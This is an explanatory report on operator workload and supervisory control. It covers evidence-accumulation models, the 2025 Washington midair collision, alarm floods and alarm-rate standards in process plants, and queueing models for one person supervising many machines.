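
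A controller's remaining capacity is hard to see from outside. Suppose a controller can check an aircraft thoroughly in 10 seconds or adequately in 5, and has to check every aircraft once a minute. The controller is busy for 50 seconds of each minute whether checking five aircraft thoroughly or ten adequately.

| | Five aircraft | Ten aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
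| Busy time per minute | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Idle time per minute | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time the controller could free by switching to quick checks | 25 seconds | none |
| Time available for an emergency | 35 seconds | 10 seconds |

Utilization is the same in both cases, and if nothing goes wrong the results may be too. An emergency that needs 25 seconds of attention would fit into the first minute but not the second. The controller is also less likely to notice the emergency when making quick checks.

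The psychologist Robert Hockey gave a more general account, the compensatory control model. According to 1Cademy's *Compensatory Control Model*, people handle well-learned tasks almost automatically under low stress. When demands exceed what this automatic control can manage, a higher level of control takes over and the person makes a deliberate effort to protect the main task. Effort is limited, so performance may fall if the demands last too long. Until then, the demands have less visible effects, such as strain or neglected side tasks, which Hockey called latent decrements.

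Szalma and Teo (2012) describe a related model in which discomfort and perceived workload start to rise at lower levels of stress than performance starts to drop. If the model is right, an operator's report that the job is getting harder is a useful warning even when the output figures are unchanged. The model would also help explain why workload ratings often correlate poorly with performance.

Some shortcuts continue to take up the operator's attention. An operator who postpones a task, rather than dropping it, has to remember to come back to it. Psychologists call this prospective memory, and it can interfere with whatever the operator does in the meantime.

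### Separating slower processing from less caution

An overloaded operator may make more mistakes because they process information more slowly or because they accept weaker evidence in order to keep up. Average response times and error rates often cannot distinguish these explanations, because both can be true at once. Evidence-accumulation models are designed to separate them using the full distribution of response times together with the errors.

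These models treat a decision as a race. In the version that Boag and colleagues use most, each possible answer has its own counter, which fills up as the person takes in evidence. For two converging aircraft, the answers might be "conflict" and "no conflict". The person gives the answer whose counter reaches its threshold first. On an average decision, if the counter starts from zero:

response time = (threshold ÷ rate of accumulation) + time to take in the display and press a key

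The rate reflects how efficiently the person is processing the information, and the threshold reflects how cautious the person is.

Suppose an operator needs 12 units of evidence to choose either answer, and the counter for the correct answer gains 4 units a second. The decision takes 3 seconds, not counting the time to take in the display and press a key. If extra load cuts the rate to 3 units a second, the same decision takes 4 seconds. An operator who is worried about a deadline may then settle for 9 units, which brings the time back to 3 seconds.

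The operator's speed now looks normal, but accuracy has fallen. Suppose the counter for the wrong answer gains 2 units a second on average, and both counters' rates vary independently from one decision to the next, with a standard deviation of 1 unit a second. The extra load then raises the share of decisions in which the wrong counter is faster from about 8 per cent to about 24 per cent. Lowering the threshold causes further errors if the counters sometimes start partly full, because a random head start matters more when the threshold is lower.

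Researchers have found both changes in simulations of real work. Boag and colleagues report that a postponed task slowed the accumulation of evidence about aircraft conflicts, so people took longer and made more errors. When the deadline was tight, they were also more likely to miss it. Every study in the review that increased time pressure found that people lowered their thresholds.

In one of these studies, people classified ships from an aerial view. When their deadlines became tighter, they put more capacity into the task, but accuracy still fell because the rates for right and wrong answers moved closer together.

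Air traffic controllers who are short of time or uncertain tend to lower their threshold for calling two aircraft a conflict. This lower caution is not always dangerous, because it produces more false alarms but makes controllers less likely to miss a real conflict. People with a postponed task may instead raise their thresholds for routine decisions, so that they don't respond automatically before remembering the postponed task. This helps them remember it but delays the routine decisions, which is risky when the deadline is short.

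Boag, Strickland and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the effects of prospective memory and ongoing task difficulty*, varied the difficulty of both tasks in the same experiment. Forty-eight students each made 1,600 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass within five nautical miles of each other, with eight seconds for each decision. On one decision in five, they had to remember to press a "redirect" key instead. In the easy version of this memory task, the cue was an aircraft speed ending in 0 or 5. In the hard version, the cue was a difference between the two speeds that ended in 7, which they had to calculate by subtraction.

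The harder memory task increased the average time for a conflict decision from 2.71 to 3.35 seconds and reduced accuracy slightly, from 80.1 to 78.6 per cent. According to the model, the students had diverted capacity from the conflict task and raised their decision thresholds for it. Someone looking only at the slower responses could have attributed them entirely to caution or entirely to overload.

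Making the conflicts harder to judge had a less visible effect on the memory task. Accuracy on the conflicts fell from 86.8 to 71.8 per cent, but the students still remembered to redirect about 76 per cent of the aircraft that needed it. The model indicates that they processed information less well for both tasks but made up for this on the memory task by lowering their threshold for redirecting, so the redirect rate alone did not show the decline.

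This demonstrates compensation much more precisely than a workload rating can, but the result depends on the model. The 2026 experiment compared only versions of one model, though the version without shared capacity fitted the data much worse. The participants were undergraduates, not controllers. The models have fitted decisions lasting up to about ten seconds, and it is less clear that they would fit a diagnosis made in several stages over many minutes.

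Where the models do fit, they can help in choosing a remedy. A clearer display may help if the information is hard to take in, and lighter duties may help if the operator has too much else to do. Training is better suited to an operator who processes information well but sets the wrong threshold.

### The collision at Washington in January 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that high workload in the control tower was one of several causes. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, presented the analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

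A tower controller supervises pilots, who can question or mishear an instruction and have their own duty to avoid other aircraft. The controller also cannot take over the flying. But like someone supervising automation, the controller has to watch several processes without controlling them directly, notice when one is going wrong and correct it before time runs out. The lessons about divided attention, postponed tasks and choosing a correction under pressure therefore also apply to supervising machines, although those about radio reception and pilots' eyesight mostly do not.

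The tower had separate positions for a local controller, who handled aeroplanes landing and taking off, and a helicopter controller. On the night of the accident, one man was working both. He later told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling about ten aircraft. He thought about asking for a second controller, but then a helicopter left the area and the traffic seemed manageable.

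In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Soper (2026) told the NTSB's board when the tower's conflict alert first activated. The other times come from Homendy's account.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. They said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and he agreed. |
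| About 90 seconds | The number of aircraft on his frequencies rose to 12: seven aeroplanes and five helicopters. |
| 26 seconds | The conflict alert first activated, with the two aircraft 1.6 miles apart. |
| About 20 seconds | He asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight. |
| About 17 seconds | He told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked most of the message. |
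| At the collision | He was talking to another airliner. |

In the last two minutes, the controller and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds. He spoke to or heard from six of the 12 aircraft and had to keep track of the other six without any contact. The NTSB reasonably inferred from these exchanges that his attention was mainly on traffic to the south and west, but nobody was recording where he looked.

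He also postponed warning the airliner's crew about the helicopter. He had already told the helicopter's crew about the airliner and intended to go back and warn the other crew, but other tasks kept coming, and he had still not done so when the alert activated about a minute and a half later. In the laboratory, holding an intention of this kind can slow people's judgement of conflicts. It is impossible to say whether it did so here, but the airliner's crew never received the warning.

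When the alert activated, the controller was finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter, and he responded after about six seconds. That was fairly quick compared with a study cited by the NTSB, in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. He recalled noticing the conflict during his normal scan and seeing that the other helicopter was "way closer" to the airliner than it should have been. He had therefore completed the first of the four steps in an intervention and at least part of the second. The main failure in the tower came at the third step, deciding what to do.

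The rules called for a safety alert telling each crew where the other aircraft was, how far away it was and, if feasible, what to do at once, such as turn or climb. To compose one, the controller would have had to work out the position of each aircraft as seen from the other and choose a manoeuvre that did not create a new conflict. The NTSB concluded that it took less mental processing to ask whether the helicopter crew had the airliner in sight and then tell them to pass behind it. It also judged that a proper alert could have given either crew time to avoid the collision.

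The question also did not help the helicopter crew tell which airliner he meant, and several were approaching in the dark. The crew had already said that they could see the airliner, and they said so again, unaware of the coming collision. A supervisor who responds to a warning by asking the supervised system whether all is well takes a similar risk, because the answer may rest on the same mistake that caused the warning.

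The controller may have lowered his threshold and settled for the first workable response, or he may equally have been processing the situation too slowly to produce a better one in time. One decision is not enough to tell which, because the models require hundreds of decisions from the same person.

### A routine shortcut and a familiar alarm

The controller had good reason to expect the helicopter to keep clear. Helicopter pilots at the airport usually separated themselves from airliners by eye in good weather. Otherwise controllers had to keep the aircraft one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, which would often have meant holding helicopters back or sending airliners round again, so they agreed to visual separation as early as they could.

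This is very close to what Sperandio described, a method that requires less effort from the controller and becomes more attractive as traffic grows. It also worked almost every time, so the loss of margin was easy to overlook. The tower's operations manager told the investigation that controllers would "just make it work". Pilots had shortcuts too. An Army instructor admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had seen it. A controller who heard such a report would believe the pilots were watching an aircraft they had not yet found.

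The controller was also used to hearing the conflict alert. It was audible during 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and controllers said it often went off for aircraft that were in no danger. Three calculations could trigger it, some based on where aircraft were heading and others on where they already were, but the sound and flashing letters were always the same. The controller therefore had to use other information to judge how serious each alert was, when he had the least capacity to spare. The NTSB recommended making the alerts reflect the severity of the conflict, which it expected would reduce controllers' load and help them react faster to the most critical alerts.

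Other people might have caught the problem, but they were also busy or less alert. An assistant controller, whose duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing when she heard the alert. The NTSB thought she should have left the notes until traffic eased. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break and was probably less alert as a result. The supervisor did not remember hearing the alert.

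In the airliner, a separate warning of nearby traffic sounded 19 seconds before the collision, as the captain was turning to line up with the runway. Both pilots had demanding visual tasks, and the helicopter was hard to pick out against the city lights. They also had instructions not to manoeuvre on this kind of warning alone. People in the tower and the cockpit had several chances to notice the conflict, but these chances were not independent, because the same surge in traffic occupied both the controller and the assistant who was supposed to back him up.

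### Why one person had both jobs, and what else went wrong

The tower combined the positions even though the NTSB found that enough controllers were on duty that night to separate them. The tower did have fewer controllers than its target. Soper reported that the positions had been separate for less than an hour and a half all day, and combined for more than five hours before the accident. Under the tower's written policy in 2016, the helicopter position "must be open" at certain hours, but in 2024 the wording was that it "should normally" be separate. In June 2024 the tower also dropped its requirement to record the reason for combining the positions.

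Some controllers preferred the combined arrangement, telling investigators that it gave them a better overall picture and reduced their workload because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague. This is a serious argument, because two people sharing a job have to discuss some of what one person would simply think through, and with very little traffic that discussion may well be the greater burden. Controllers also mentioned benefits that come only with two people, including less radio congestion and a second pair of eyes.

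With 12 aircraft, separate positions would have given the local controller and his assistant seven aeroplanes and a colleague five helicopters. The NTSB concluded that the traffic justified the split and that the helicopter might then have received an earlier and more useful warning. That is uncertain, because a second controller could have trusted visual separation just as much.

The decision to separate the positions depended on people whose judgement of the workload was unreliable. The local controller said he would have asked for help if two more helicopters had arrived. The supervisor, who could have separated the positions at any time, told investigators there had been no need because there was only one helicopter at a time. According to the traffic record, five helicopters were on frequency 90 seconds before the collision. The NTSB recommended a risk-assessment tool for supervisors,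 limits on how long they work without relief, and a written reason whenever a tower combines another position with local control.

Workload was also only part of the explanation. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its probable cause with failures by the Federal Aviation Administration, which had placed a helicopter route very close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed it and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk, and with the air traffic system's excessive reliance on visual separation. It lists the tower team's high workload as an additional cause, alongside the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum height.

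A safer helicopter route could have prevented the deaths even if the controller had been just as busy and late. In March 2025, well before it finished analysing his workload, the NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration to close that stretch of the route to helicopters whenever airliners were landing on that runway.

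## Alarm floods and the design of alarm displays

The Washington controller had to interpret one kind of conflict alert, but a refinery can have thousands of different alarms. The International Society of Automation's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal of an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. In practice, engineers often use the rule in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) that a flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

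### How one fault sets off many alarms

Suppose the pump that supplies cooling water to three chemical reactors stops.

1. The pump's own alarm sounds, followed by alarms for low water flow and low water pressure.
2. Each reactor warms up and sets off alarms for high temperature, very high temperature and high pressure.
3. Protective systems stop the three pumps that feed the reactors. Each stop sets off an alarm, and so do the low flow in each feed line and the low level in each tank downstream.

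That makes 21 alarms from one fault, all of them true. The operator learns little from the last nine except that the protection worked. A reading that hovers around its limit can also set off the same alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. If each of the three pressure alarms sounds ten times, the total rises to 48.

Real floods can be much larger. In Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, Peter Bullemer and colleagues report testing operators on simulated floods that averaged 110 alarms per ten minutes. Only about 30 of these were different alarms, so each sounded three to four times on average.

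Most modern plants show alarms in a list sorted by time. At 11 alarms a minute, a 20-line list pushes the first alarm off the screen in less than two minutes. The lines move while the operator is reading them, and urgent alarms disappear along with trivial ones. To see them again, the operator has to scroll or change pages, which means looking away from the displays used to run the plant. An operator who is busy elsewhere will also not notice when an earlier alarm clears by itself.

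The order of the list can also mislead. If the cooling pump's coupling breaks but its motor keeps turning, there may be no pump alarm, and the list will start with low flow. A slow sensor may report a cause after its effects. Alarms from unrelated equipment appear in between. The operator has to pick out the alarms that belong together and work out how the equipment connects them, so element interactivity is high even though each line is easy to read.

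### The explosion at Milford Haven

Excessive alarms contributed to an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident and summarised its findings in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

An electrical storm disturbed several units that morning, and lightning started a fire that led to the shutdown of the crude distillation unit. Soon the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was the only unit in its part of the site still running. A valve at the outlet of one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid until it was full and the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not designed for it. A pipe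 failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited about 110 metres away and exploded about five hours after the trouble began.

HSE concluded that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective, and it criticised the control-room graphics for giving no overview of the process. These problems probably made each other worse. As at Three Mile Island, a valve indication was wrong, so the operators needed other evidence. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have shown that liquid was building up. Without an overview, an operator would have had to find those readings on separate displays while new alarms kept arriving.

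The effect of the alarms is uncertain, because HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had hours to shut it down, so their difficulty was probably more in understanding the situation than in acting fast enough.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes HSE's 1997 advice that plants should make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish from others and limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. HSE also advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. A later research report for HSE concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry and preventable.

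### How false alarms teach people to ignore them

During an alarm flood, even an operator who trusts every alarm does not have time to read them all. False alarms cause problems at much lower alarm rates, because operators learn that most alarms are not worth reading.

A fairly good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if the event it detects is rare. Suppose a gas detector catches 99 per cent of leaks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the hours without a leak, and leaks occur in one hour out of a thousand. Over 10,000 hours, it gives about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones. An operator who ignores the alarms will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will miss every leak the detector catches. Reducing false alarms to 0.1 per cent of hours would make about half the alarms true.

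Operators at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where an explosion occurred in 1998, routinely ignored alarms. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, from an oil and gas industry group, says they had little choice, with 300 to 400 alarms a day and 8,500 during one incident. During that incident, alarms came at 12 a minute, too fast for anyone to deal with them all. The daily figure averages roughly one every four minutes, which leaves time to read each alarm but often not to investigate it. The operators may therefore have learned to ignore alarms on ordinary days, before a flood made it unavoidable.

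The IChemE Safety Centre also expects operators to behave differently in the two situations. Too many alarms during stable operation lead operators to doubt them and get used to ignoring them, much as people may stop examining repeated permission prompts from AI agents. During an upset, operators are likely to realise that something is wrong but give up on the alarms and look for the cause another way. Of the four steps in an intervention, the habit of ignoring alarms mainly affects noticing, while a flood mainly affects understanding. The same plant can have both problems, and Dadashi and Sharples report that both make it harder to diagnose faults in railway infrastructure.

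A few badly configured alarms may cause most of the noise. HPOG describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85 per cent of all alarm activity, and one sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 per cent. The average rate fell by 26 per cent, from about one alarm a minute to about one every 80 seconds. Silencing the nine alarms would have reduced the rate by 85 per cent, although some may have been signalling real faults that needed repair.

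Operators also disagree about which alarms are a nuisance. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) reports a study in which qualified operators at a British plant worked through identical simulated scenarios and rated each alarm as requiring action, requiring a check, worth noting, of little use or a nuisance. In one scenario, 13 operators rated 28 alarms. All 13 rated one alarm as requiring action, but another alarm received all five ratings. Overall agreement was 0.175 on a scale where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

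Some of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire, because an operator can reasonably both check a reading and note the alarm. But removing alarms on the advice of one experienced person would be risky. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends reviewing the alarms with a team of experts from several disciplines.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Researchers at Louisiana State University tested alarm rates in simulations of a liquid pipeline (Uhack, 2010, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators*). Each of 39 volunteers worked through ten scenarios, five with a chronological alarm list and five with a categorical list, which grouped alarms by priority. The study measured how long volunteers took to acknowledge an alarm and start correcting the problem, and whether they did the right thing.

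Performance was almost identical at the four lowest rates, from 1 to 10 alarms per ten minutes, and much worse at 20. David Strobhar, an engineer with the industry consortium that funded the work, described the results in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010). He said people performed about 40 per cent better at the highest rate when the alarms were grouped by priority. A 2015 journal article with the same title as Uhack's thesis recommended no more than one alarm a minute and a categorical display.

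The participants in that study were students trained on the simulator. Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs, with these combinations of rate and display:

| Alarms per 10 minutes | Chronological | Categorical |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | yes | no |
| 20 | yes | yes |
| 25 | yes | yes |
| 30 | no | yes |

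Response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes, which suggests a limit well above that of the students. Average response times were shorter with the categorical display, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A difference in speed alone could explain why the two limits differ. If alarms arrive at a steady rate and the operator handles them one at a time, the operator keeps up as long as the alarms from each ten minutes take less than ten minutes to handle. A student who needs 40 seconds per alarm has 400 seconds of work at 10 alarms per ten minutes and 800 at 20, but only 600 seconds in which to do it. At the higher rate, unfinished work accumulates, so performance can be steady up to a point and then fall sharply. An experienced operator who needs 22 seconds per alarm has 550 seconds of work at 25 alarms and 660 at 30. The students' limit would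 then be between 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes, and the operators' between 25 and 30.

The studies do not establish that this is the reason. Uhack tested no rate between 10 and 20 alarms every ten minutes, so the students might have coped with 15. Buddaraju tested no rate below 15, so the operators may already have been doing worse at 15 than they would have at 5 or 10. Buddaraju's study is therefore not a safe basis for concluding that a plant can send its operators 25 alarms every ten minutes. Both studies found the change at the highest rate they tested. The rate is also a poor guide to how difficult each alarm is, and an unfamiliar fault could take far longer than 40 seconds to diagnose.

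The evidence for categorical displays is somewhat stronger than Buddaraju's result alone suggests. Datta (2014), in *Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response*, compared chronological, categorical and revised categorical displays with 31 participants, at 10 and 20 alarms per ten minutes. Response times and accuracy differed significantly between the displays, and the revised categorical display did best. Each participant used only one display, so only about ten people used each.

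Sorting alarms by priority helps an operator choose what to deal with next. It is less helpful for finding a common cause, because alarms from the same fault can have different priorities.

### Grouping alarms by equipment

An operator cannot deal one by one with 110 alarms in ten minutes and has to recognise a pattern instead. Bullemer and colleagues studied this task with 45 operators from four plants run by the South African company Sasol. Each operator faced six simulated floods lasting 8 to 10 minutes, with 6 to 11 areas of the plant in alarm. The operators had to identify the equipment in trouble, the key alarms and the underlying conditions.

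The study compared a traditional list with two displays that had a panel for each equipment area above the list. In one, alarms were stacked within each panel with the newest at the top. In the other, they ran from left to right in chronological order, so an operator could see where the alarms were and how the trouble had developed. With all three displays, an operator could select an area to see only its alarms.

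The researchers taught all the operators to choose an area, look for a pattern in its alarms, record the problem and then acknowledge all of that area's alarms together. Operators who followed this method more closely identified more of the problems. Following it closely helped more with the time-based panels than with the traditional list, and operators who did so with those panels got the best results.

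Despite two hours of training, many operators went back to the method they used at work, leaving all the areas in the list and ignoring the summary. This made the three displays almost equivalent. Some operators believed they were doing better that way because they did not know how many alarms they were missing. Their training had not included feedback on performance, and Bullemer and colleagues think adding it would help.

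Better operators may have been more willing to use the recommended method, so the correlation does not show how much the method contributed. The operators also interpreted the alarms without having to control a plant at the same time. In a separate three-month trial in a control room, all the operators at one console and half of those at another chose the time-based display over the old one and asked to keep it. Their preference is useful evidence, but weaker than faster or more accurate diagnosis in a real upset would be.

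The tendency to go back to old habits is also a problem for displays that change layout. Strobhar reported that operators often prefer chronological lists, and that two control-system manufacturers were considering displays that would switch to priority order when the alarm rate became high. Operators would then have to use the less practised layout when they most needed the display. Using the same layout all the time, or switching often enough in training for operators to learn both, would avoid this.

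### Removing alarms and automating the response

Alarm rationalization means reviewing each alarm to decide whether the operator needs it, what priority it should have and when it should sound. A more advanced version, state-based alarming, changes the alarms according to what the plant is doing. In the cooling-pump example, it could suppress the low-flow alarms from feed pumps that the protective system had stopped.

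Simonson and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, tested these methods with 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant. *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (Chemical Processing, 2021), by some of the same researchers, gives more detail. In a realistic simulation, a refrigeration compressor failed and the operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves, shutting off pumps and burning off excess gas in a flare. One valve stayed open when the operator tried to close it, but the display showed it as closed. The operator had to find this fault while dealing with the compressor failure.

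The compressor failure produced about 250 alarms without rationalization and about five with state-based alarms. In some scenarios, a program called safe park also did most of the routine work, which reduced the operator's control actions from about 120 to about eight.

| Change | Reported workload | Gas sent to the flare |
|---|---|---|
| State-based alarms | fell substantially | about the same |
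| Safe park automation | fell | fell |

Removing nearly all the alarms made the work feel easier but did not noticeably reduce the amount of gas flared. The researchers measured the gas flared from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so the total would probably have fallen if fewer alarms had led operators to the valve much sooner. Perhaps none of the remaining alarms pointed to it. A shorter list cannot reveal a fault that has no alarm and looks normal on the display. The finding also fits the earlier evidence that workload ratings are a poor guide to performance.

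The journal abstract is more favourable, reporting that both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance. It also describes three levels of alarm management, not two. But the analysis tested the outcomes together, so a large effect on workload can make the combined result significant even when flaring hardly changes. The trade article concludes that the alarm methods improved system performance, but its flaring result does not support this.

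The benefit of safe park may not have depended on the operator's attention, because the program isolated the plant automatically, which could reduce flaring even if the operator noticed nothing sooner. The program had been in use at the site for about 20 years, so the operators knew it well. They had also been told to expect a valve failure, a warning they would not get in a real emergency.

Earlier research by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, had found that better alarm configuration could make floods much smaller but not small enough for operators to manage. The reduction from 250 alarms to five seems to be an exception, but the engineers were designing for a known event for which the plant had an emergency procedure. An unanticipated fault might match none of the programmed states, or might match the wrong one and cause the system to hide an important alarm.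 EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) includes an example of a hazard study to carry out before suppressing alarms.

### The limits in the standards and the evidence for them

Two documents are the main references for alarm rates. ISA-18.2, formally ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), is an American standard with a closely related international version, IEC 62682. EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, now in its fourth edition. The IChemE Safety Centre compared their limits for a single operator in 2021, using the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191:

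| Measure | ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 | EEMUA 191 | Rated poor by IChemE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes in stable operation | about 1 | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | 20 | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | less than 1% | no figure listed | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms left on for a long period, such as 24 hours | fewer than 5 | fewer than 10 | more than 20 |

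The average of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Ten alarms in ten minutes, the limit for an upset, would then require 100 minutes of work. That limit makes sense only if many of the alarms have a common cause or need very little attention.

A plant could be in flood throughout its only emergency of the month and still meet the limit on time in flood, because one per cent of a 30-day month is about seven hours. The plant therefore needs to examine what happened in each upset as well as the monthly figures.

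According to Strobhar, the EEMUA limits came largely from consensus rather than experiments in process control, and ISA adopted essentially the same numbers. Many plants were well above these limits. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) cites an HSE survey that found an average of about five alarms per ten minutes.

Uhack's results give some support to a limit of ten alarms during an upset, but they come from students. Strobhar thought they contradicted EEMUA's advice on ordinary operation, because theguide described ten alarms every ten minutes as "very likely to be unacceptable", yet the students performed as well at that rate as at one. The disagreement is smaller if the guide's figure refers to a long-term average. People may cope with ten alarms in a short exercise but not for a whole shift alongside their other work, a possibility that none of the Louisiana studies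 tested.

Atkinson shows how a tentative figure can come to look better established than it is. The usefulness questionnaire that operators used in his study first appeared in a research report for HSE, which combined the ratings into a score using weights described there as "fairly arbitrary". In 1999, EEMUA's guide, which drew heavily on that report, set a target score of less than 2.0. It left out the caveat about the weights but included a warning that the target came from industrial experience, not theory. That warning was gone by the 2013 edition. The 2024 edition still includes the questionnaire, with an example of how to weight the results.

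## One supervisor for many machines

An alarm list gives an operator many signals from one plant. A person who supervises a fleet of drones, robots or driverless taxis looks after separate machines, and one may need help while the supervisor is still dealing with another. Engineers often model this person as a server with a queue, like the only cashier in a shop. Each machine that needs help joins the queue, and the longer it waits, the less time remains in which an intervention would still work.

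### Fan-out

Fan-out is the estimated number of machines one person can serve. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) describes the two measurements that researchers working on ground robots used to estimate it. Neglect time is how long a machine can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance to that level.

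A single machine alternates between the two. While it runs by itself, the person is free to help others, and the number of other machines that fit into the gap is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Counting the first machine as well gives:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

With a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, a supervisor can attend to four other machines while one runs unattended, so the fan-out is five. Each machine needs attention every 150 seconds, and five 30-second interactions take up all of that time, so the supervisor is always busy. If one interaction takes 40 seconds, each of the other four machines waits an extra 10 seconds for its turn.

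Nehme and Cummings list the conditions the formula depends on: the machines need help one at a time, the operator never sits idle while a machine needs attention, and the operator always turns to the right machine. Since none of these conditions holds for long in practice, fan-out is best read as an upper limit. The formula also leaves out how well the whole mission goes. Later models added the costs of running each vehicle and of missing targets, and looked for the fleet size with the lowest total.

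### How long a machine waits

Real requests for help come in bunches, even when nothing links them. The simplest model of this has requests arriving at random, at a steady average rate, for one supervisor who deals with them in order. The average wait before help starts is then:

average wait = average task time × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

For tasks that take 30 seconds on average, the model gives these results:

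| Utilization | Average wait | Share of requests that wait more than 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 7% |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 21% |
| 90% | 270 seconds | 60% |

Raising the share of time a supervisor is busy from 50 to 70 per cent adds 40 seconds to the average wait, and raising it from 70 to 90 per cent adds 200. Supervisors need idle time to catch up when requests arrive close together, and at 90 per cent they have only six idle minutes an hour. If a machine needs help within two minutes, the last column matters more than the average, because it gives the chance that an intervention is too late before the supervisor has even looked at the problem.

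The model assumes many short tasks and a few long ones. If every task took exactly 30 seconds, the average waits would be half as long. It also assumes that the supervisor works at the same speed however long the queue is, unlike Sperandio's air traffic controllers, who switched to quicker methods. Finally, it assumes that new requests arrive at the same rate no matter how many machines are already waiting.

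That last assumption is wrong for a fixed fleet, because a machine waiting for help does not send another request. The queue cannot be longer than the fleet, and new requests become rarer as the queue grows. The next table uses the same 120 and 30 seconds, but as averages, with both times varying at random.

| Machines in the fleet | Utilization | Average wait | Average wait in the first model at the same utilization |
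|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds | 67 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds | 121 seconds |
| 6 | 88% | 54 seconds | 226 seconds |
| 8 | 97% | 98 seconds | 956 seconds |

With five machines, the number fan-out allows, the supervisor is busy 80 per cent of the time rather than 100, because sometimes no machine needs attention. The waits are much shorter than in the first model, but the fleet gets less done, since a waiting machine is not working properly. On average, 3.2 of the five machines are working. Adding three more raises that average only to 3.9, and it could not exceed four however large the fleet.

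### Delays that come from the person

These queues contain a supervisor who knows at once which machines need help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, extended the fan-out formula to cover a person who does not:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + time before the operator notices) + 1

In the earlier example, 10 seconds of queueing and a 20-second delay in noticing the problem would reduce the fan-out from five to three. Interaction time also includes some human delay, because operators need time to work out what is wrong and refamiliarize themselves with the details of that vehicle.

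Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves. The operators changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened, and most also had to give the commands to arm and fire. Each person did one session with seven such changes and one with 13.

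The delays averaged 82 seconds for interaction, 35 for queueing and 264 for problems the operator had not noticed. Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, and others let a drone fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. With the delays included, predicted capacity in the harder session was 36 to 67 per cent lower than under the original formula.

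The smallest reduction came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted periods when the operator would soon be overloaded and suggested how to reschedule. This seems to have backfired in the harder session, where people using it fixated on removing future bottlenecks and neglected the drones that needed immediate attention. Their queueing delays were as long as those of people who had only a table of text. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a companion paper by Cummings and Mitchell, links this to a button for requesting later target times, which operators used to try to perfect the schedule.

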